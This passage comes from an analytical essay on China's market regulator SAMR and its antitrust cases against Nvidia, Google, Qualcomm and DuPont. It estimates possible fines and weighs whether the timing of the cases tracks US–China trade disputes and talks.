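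SAMR's rules treat breaching an approval decision as implementing a merger unlawfully, and Article 58 of the amended Anti-Monopoly Law sets the penalty. If the merger restricts or may restrict competition, SAMR can fine the company up to 10 percent of its sales in the previous year. If it does not, the maximum fine is 5 million yuan, or about $700,000. The minimum fine of 1 percent of sales comes from Article 57, on abuse of dominance, and would apply only if SAMR also brought that kind of case.

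Nvidia therefore has a strong interest in showing that the breach did not harm competition. It could point out that its absence from China's data centres has helped its Chinese rivals. In its August report, it complained that being shut out had "helped our competitors build larger developer and customer ecosystems". SAMR could answer that Article 58 concerns the merger's effect on competition, and that it found in 2020 that the merger might restrict competition without the conditions. On this view, a breach revives that risk, regardless of how Chinese chipmakers have fared. The wording of Article 58 seems to favour SAMR, though the result would be odd if Nvidia's breach mainly created room for competitors.

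The maximum fine also depends on the date of the breach. Under the 2008 version of the law, it was 500,000 yuan for an unlawful merger. The Ministry of Commerce applied that version in 2014, when it fined the American disk-drive maker Western Digital 600,000 yuan for two breaches of merger conditions. The amended law took effect on 1 August 2022, and Washington restricted the A100 and H100 later that month. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, a regulator applies the law in force at the time of the violation unless a later one is milder, so the amended law's higher fines should apply to everything Nvidia did because of these controls. Nvidia might argue that the old law applies because it implemented the merger in April 2020, but SAMR is accusing it of what it did afterwards. The old maximum should apply to any tying that ended before August 2022.

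Neither version specifies whether "sales" means sales in China or worldwide, but past practice suggests it means sales in China. In 2015 another Chinese agency fined Qualcomm 8 percent of its sales in China for abusing its dominance, and in 2021 SAMR fined the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba 4 percent of its domestic sales. Both agencies applied the same statutory phrase.

Article 63 lets SAMR multiply a fine by two to five if the violation is especially serious in its circumstances, impact and consequences. The theoretical maximum fine is therefore 50 percent of a year's sales.

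It is also unclear which year's sales SAMR would use. It opened the Alibaba case in December 2020 and based the fine on sales in 2019. Using the year before the case opened would mean 2023 for Nvidia, which roughly matches the company's fiscal year ending in January 2024. If SAMR instead used the year before its decision, a fine decided in 2026 would be based on the fiscal year ending in January 2026. The table applies the percentages to Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, as given in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*.

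| Fiscal year ending | Revenue from China | Fine at 4% (Alibaba's rate) | Fine at 10% | Fine at 10%, multiplied by five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.2 billion | $6.2 billion |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $0.8 billion | $2.0 billion | $9.8 billion |

These figures may be too high. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) explains that Nvidia now counts revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters instead of the shipping destination. Chips that a Chinese company buys for a data centre in Singapore therefore count as Chinese revenue. Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* gives $17.1 billion for the year ending in January 2025, apparently on the older measure. Using that figure would lower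 the 10 percent fine from $2.5 billion to $1.7 billion.

If SAMR instead used Nvidia's worldwide sales, which were $215.9 billion in the year ending in January 2026, 10 percent would be $21.6 billion and five times that would be $108 billion. A fine on that basis seems very unlikely given the Qualcomm case.

### What Nvidia still has to lose in China

A fine of $2 billion would equal about two days of Nvidia's revenue at the rate of the quarter that ended in July 2026. SAMR's other powers could matter more. Article 58 lets it order a company to sell shares or assets and restore the pre-merger situation. In theory that could mean separating Mellanox from Nvidia six years after the purchase, although SAMR would have trouble enforcing such an order against businesses in Israel and the United States. Nvidia also warns investors of more limited measures, including restrictions on its networking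 business.

SAMR would have had more leverage over Nvidia a few years ago, when the company's data-centre sales in China were worth billions of dollars a year. Those sales have since nearly disappeared. H200s shipped under the new licences made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026. Its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 again assumes no data-centre processor revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). SAMR still has some leverage because Nvidia sells gaming and workstation chips in China and wants to return to the data-centre market there. But a ban on data-centre chips would now mostly block future sales that Nvidia does not include in its forecasts.

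SAMR had not announced a final decision by early December 2026, almost 15 months after the preliminary finding, and has not explained the delay. In its August report, Nvidia still discussed what would happen "if" regulators concluded that it had broken the conditions. The 120-day period for the further investigation may not have started, because it begins only once complete documents have been submitted. If SAMR bases the fine on sales in the year before its decision, waiting until 2027 would probably reduce the maximum, since Nvidia has sold so little to Chinese data centres in 2026.

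## Are these actions moves in the US–China rivalry?

Of all SAMR's actions against American companies, its Google investigation looks most like retaliation. On 4 February 2025, an extra 10 percent American tariff on Chinese goods took effect. Minutes later, according to TRT World's *China probes Google for violating anti-monopoly law* (2025), SAMR announced that it suspected Google of breaking the Anti-Monopoly Law. The announcement was one line on its website. The same day, China announced tariffs on American coal, gas, oil and farm machinery, put export controls on more minerals and added two American companies to its "unreliable entities" list. Thompson Hine's *China Announces Retaliatory Tariffs and Other Trade Actions Against the U.S* (2025) counts the investigation as part of China's response to the American tariff.

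Google had little business in China for SAMR to threaten. It withdrew its search engine in 2010, and its remaining business there is mostly advertising for Chinese companies that want customers abroad, according to the Shanghai lawyer You Yunting, cited in *China Launches Antitrust Probe into Google’s Market Dominance* (Du and Jia, 2025).

Android, Google's phone software, gave SAMR a more plausible complaint. Chinese phone makers such as Oppo and Xiaomi need Google's apps to sell phones in most other countries. To get those apps, they have had to accept anti-fragmentation terms, which restrict them from selling phones that run modified versions of Android. MLex understood that SAMR had been looking at these terms for some years and that Chinese device makers had accused Google of abusing its dominance. The European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018, partly for obstructing modified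 versions of Android. SAMR probably had a file on Google long before the tariffs, which would explain how it could announce a case within minutes.

On 18 September 2025, the Financial Times reported that SAMR was dropping its case against Google, citing two people briefed on the decision. Presidents Trump and Xi were due to speak the next day, and Bloomberg Law's *China Drops Google Probe During US Trade Talks, FT Says* (2025) suggested the decision could be seen as a peace offering. Google had not received formal notice, according to a Reuters summary in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

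SAMR may not have closed the case for good. The newspaper described the decision as a termination, or "zhongzhi", as quoted in OODA Loop's *China drops Google antitrust probe during US trade talks*. But the Chinese legal terms for termination (终止) and suspension (中止) are both pronounced that way, and SAMR can resume a suspended case. SAMR had announced neither when Trivium China's *China reportedly drops antitrust probe into Google* (2025) covered the story a day later. In February 2026, Slaughter and May's *A look back at the Year of the Snake* still found little public information on the status of the case.

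### Qualcomm closes a deal it said it would abandon

On 10 October 2025 SAMR opened a case against Qualcomm over its purchase of Autotalks, an Israeli company whose chips let cars exchange data with each other and with roadside equipment. China Daily's *China's top market regulator says probe into Qualcomm a routine law enforcement* (2025) gives SAMR's account. The deal fell below the turnover thresholds for notification, but SAMR wrote to Qualcomm on 12 March 2024, telling it to submit the deal for review and not to close it before clearance. Qualcomm replied two days later that it would abandon the purchase, then completed it in June 2025 without informing SAMR. An official also said that SAMR had acted on new complaints and that Qualcomm had acknowledged the facts.

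Qualcomm said it was cooperating, according to Caixin Global's *Qualcomm Admits Closing Autotalks Deal Without Approval as China Opens Antitrust Probe* (2025). The company might argue that SAMR's letter covered the deal Qualcomm abandoned in 2024 and not a later agreement to buy the same company. That defence would be weak, because the letter had warned Qualcomm that SAMR thought the deal might threaten competition.

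Other regulators had also seen a possible competition problem in Qualcomm's original deal to buy Autotalks. Sweden's competition authority asked the European Commission to examine it in 2023. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an inquiry in February 2024 and ended it after Qualcomm assured it that the merger was off, according to the CMA's *Qualcomm Incorporated / Autotalks Ltd merger inquiry*. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission were concerned that the deal might harm competition, and the agency's competition director called its abandonment "a win for car buyers".

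Qualcomm's fine could be about $700,000 if SAMR finds no threat to competition, or normally up to 10 percent of revenue if it does. Caixin Global gives Qualcomm's 2024 revenue in China as $17.8 billion, which would make that maximum about $1.8 billion.

### What happened when

SAMR also investigated DuPont, an American chemicals company, and later suspended the case. The table lists SAMR's actions alongside American measures, trade talks and other Chinese agencies' actions.

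| Date | American measures and talks | Other Chinese measures | SAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–9 December 2024 | New controls on AI memory chips and chipmaking equipment (2nd) | Ban on exports of several minerals to the United States (3rd) | Opens Nvidia case (9th) |
| 4 February 2025 | Extra 10 percent tariff takes effect | Tariffs and mineral export controls | Opens Google case |
| 2–4 April 2025 | Trump announces "reciprocal" tariffs (2nd) | Retaliatory tariffs (4th) | Opens DuPont case (4th) |
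| 29 May–14 July 2025 | Washington restricts chip-design software, then lifts the restrictions (2 July) | — | Approves Synopsys–Ansys (14 July) |
| 22 July 2025 | Trade talks due the following week | — | Suspends DuPont case |
| 13–15 September 2025 | Madrid trade talks (14th–15th) | Anti-dumping case on American analog chips (13th) | Announces preliminary finding against Nvidia (15th) |
| 18–19 September 2025 | Trump and Xi speak (19th) | — | Reportedly drops Google case (18th) |
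| 29 September–10 October 2025 | Export restrictions extended to subsidiaries of listed companies (29th) | New rare-earth export controls (9th) | Opens Qualcomm case (10th) |
| 30 October–10 November 2025 | Trump and Xi meet in Busan; Washington pauses the subsidiaries rule | October's rare-earth controls paused | Announces no end to the Nvidia case |
| 14 May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | — | Nvidia case still undecided |

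### The bargaining argument

Some commentators have little doubt about what this pattern means. MLex's *China refashions antitrust for leverage abroad, control at home* (2026) argues that China "weaponized antitrust in 2025" as a lever against American companies. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb writes, in *Navigating the Evolving Global Antitrust Landscape*, that SAMR "continued using antitrust as a tool" amid geopolitical tension. Their argument has roughly these premises:

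- SAMR announces cases against American companies close to American trade measures or talks.
- SAMR can choose when to announce them.
- SAMR eases its cases when talks advance.

If all of these hold, SAMR is probably using the cases as bargaining chips.

The dates fit the first premise, but there were so many American measures and talks in 2025 that many other dates would have fitted too. Four of SAMR's five hostile announcements came within a week of a measure or talks. The exception, the Qualcomm case, came 11 days after the subsidiaries rule. If half of all days fell within a week of such an event, at least four of five announcements would do so by chance about one time in five.

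The match in timing between SAMR's actions and other Chinese measures is harder to attribute to chance. SAMR opened the Google and DuPont cases on the same days that China announced retaliatory tariffs. It announced the Nvidia finding two days after the anti-dumping case and opened the Qualcomm case a day after the rare-earth controls. Coincidence is less likely here because China announced such measures on far fewer days than there were US actions or trade talks that could have prompted them. Someone senior to SAMR may have coordinated the announcements, or SAMR may have known what the other agencies were planning.

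SAMR has wide discretion over timing because no deadline forces it to open an investigation. The American controls that seem to lie behind the Nvidia case began in 2022, but SAMR did not open the case until December 2024, days after Washington tightened a different set of controls. It also reportedly reached its preliminary finding weeks before announcing it during the Madrid talks, though no official has confirmed this. If this is true, SAMR held the finding back until it was useful but did not invent it for the talks.

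The evidence that SAMR eases cases when talks advance is more mixed. SAMR suspended the DuPont investigation the week before a round of trade talks. MLex's *SAMR 'suspends' DuPont antitrust probe ahead of China–US trade talks next week* (2025) reported that the suspension was widely viewed as "both procedurally novel and diplomatically timed". The law allows suspension when a company offers commitments, but SAMR did not publicly explain why it suspended this case. The reported Google decision was also conveniently timed.

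But SAMR toughened its position on Nvidia that same week. The Financial Times, as summarized by Reuters, interpreted this as Beijing showing flexibility on Google while shifting its regulatory pressure to Nvidia. That may well be right, but if leniency counts as a concession and severity counts as pressure, almost anything SAMR does will fit the argument.

SAMR also kept approving American deals. Gibson Dunn reports that on 16 September 2025, the day after the Nvidia finding, SAMR restarted its paused review of the American company Keysight's purchase of Spirent, a British maker of network-testing equipment. It cleared the deal with conditions by the end of the month. SAMR could easily have delayed the deal longer if it had been set on hurting American companies. Skadden's *China Is Clearing More Global Deals* (2025) cites such approvals as evidence of a "pragmatic" regulator that balances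 national interests against support for trade.

### Are the legal grounds invented?

An antitrust case can have a sound legal basis even if its timing is political. A regulator may ignore a real violation for years and pursue it only after a political dispute.

The Qualcomm case has the soundest basis. Qualcomm closed its purchase of Autotalks after SAMR had told it not to, and regulators in other countries had also worried about the merger. Trivium China's *SAMR opens anti-monopoly probe into Qualcomm* (2025) called the deal "an easy target". The timing is harder to interpret. SAMR opened the case only about four months after the deal closed, which is not long for a regulator that has to receive complaints and check them. But SAMR announced it in the middle of a fresh trade dispute, and Bloomberg Law's *China Opens Antitrust Probe of Qualcomm’s Autotalks Deal* (2025) noted that a meeting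 of the two countries' leaders was approaching.

Nvidia has its own interpretation of its supply promise, but it admits selling China weaker chips. The complaint about Google is plausible, though SAMR has never said publicly what Google did wrong. SAMR has given no details of DuPont's suspected conduct either, which makes that case the hardest to defend on the public evidence.

SAMR's treatment of Chinese companies also counts against the idea that its competition enforcement is a pretext. In 2021 it fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, three times the 6.1 billion yuan that another Chinese agency fined Qualcomm in 2015. Of 17 penalty decisions that Chinese antitrust authorities issued in 2025, seven involved pharmaceutical companies and two public utilities, according to Chambers. In January 2026 SAMR announced an investigation of Ctrip, a large Chinese travel platform.

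These cases show that SAMR enforces the law at home, but not that it picks foreign targets without regard to politics. Slaughter and May observes that each of the year's prominent foreign investigations involved a major American group, and that SAMR preferred "public signalling at key moments" to explaining its legal theories. If SAMR chose foreign targets purely on competition grounds, one would expect at least one European or Japanese company among them.

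Beijing says SAMR is simply applying the law. The official who discussed Qualcomm called the case routine and promised an objective and impartial investigation. But according to Slaughter and May, SAMR's head, Luo Wen, said in late 2024 that the agency would strengthen foreign-related antitrust enforcement "steadily and prudently" in strategically important sectors. Luo was openly saying that strategic importance affects where SAMR looks, though not that SAMR uses cases in trade talks.

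### Do the cases help Chinese chipmakers?

China wants to replace foreign chips with its own. *Antitrust China 2024 Annual Review* (2025), by the Chinese law firm Fangda Partners, links the Nvidia and Google investigations to the government's efforts to boost semiconductor self-sufficiency. The Google case fits this explanation poorly, since it reportedly concerned phone software and would have helped phone makers.

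Other Chinese agencies did more than SAMR to turn buyers away from Nvidia. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned the company over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. By September, China had barred domestic technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to Storyboard18's *China drops antitrust probe into Google, escalates pressure on Nvidia and Intel* (2025). Kahn's *China says Nvidia violated antitrust laws as it ratchets up pressure* (2025) reported that China had also required publicly owned data centres to get more than half their chips from domestic producers.

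SAMR appears to object that Nvidia sold China weaker chips than it sold elsewhere, which almost contradicts this policy. Nvidia could fix that only by selling China better chips, which would make it harder for Huawei and other Chinese companies to replace it. The case is therefore an awkward way to protect Chinese chipmakers, although it might help them indirectly by convincing buyers that Nvidia is an unreliable supplier. It is more useful to Chinese negotiators who want Washington to relax its export controls.

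The merger conditions mainly protect Chinese buyers, and SAMR's use of them extends well beyond chips and American companies. When SAMR approved a joint venture between two Chilean lithium miners in November 2025, it required them to supply Chinese customers with minimum annual volumes for ten years, Gibson Dunn reports. It also set supply conditions on the grain traders Bunge and Viterra. China depends heavily on imported lithium and soybeans, as it does on foreign chip-design software, and SAMR appears to treat that dependence as a reason to demand guarantees whoever the seller is. The promise to keep Mellanox technology out of the United States also protects Chinese buyers, in this case from the US government.

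### Did China promise to end the investigations?

After Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October 2025, the two governments published different accounts of what they had agreed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced, without giving a deadline, that China would end its antitrust, anti-dumping and other investigations of American companies that make or supply chips. This would cover Nvidia and Qualcomm, and perhaps DuPont, which sold materials used in chipmaking.

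MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, announced no such promise. It described the suspension of tariffs, export controls and port measures in some detail, often giving the length of each. On company investigations, it mentioned only a consensus on "the handling of individual cases involving relevant enterprises", without naming any company, agency or outcome. When a reporter asked on 27 November about a formal trade agreement, MOFCOM (2025) referred to its earlier statement.

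Even that vague phrase supports the bargaining argument, because China's own commerce ministry acknowledged that the negotiators had discussed individual companies' cases. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that such cases are purely a matter for the regulators. The ministry might have meant other cases, such as American action against Chinese companies, but the White House account makes it likely that SAMR's investigations were among them.

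Part of the wider deal took effect quickly. Washington paused its subsidiaries rule for a year from 10 November, which the Chinese commerce ministry called an important step, according to Beijing Review's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025). But on 4 November, Trivium China had already asked in *US says China will drop antitrust probes into US chip companies* (2025) whether China was really dropping the antitrust cases.

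By February 2026, China had publicly suspended its case against DuPont and reportedly dropped its case against Google, while Slaughter and May could find little on the progress of the Qualcomm case. Relations between the two governments continued to improve. Trump and Xi met again in May, and in June MOFCOM (2026) said the two sides had agreed to set up a Board of Trade to discuss tariff cuts. The Nvidia case was nevertheless still undecided in early December.

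I think it is more likely that the negotiators reached a loose understanding and the White House presented it as a commitment than that China broke a firm promise. The White House had similarly publicised Xi's supposed openness to the Qualcomm–NXP deal in 2018. Beijing may also have kept the Nvidia case open to use in later talks, but an ordinary unfinished investigation would look the same from outside.
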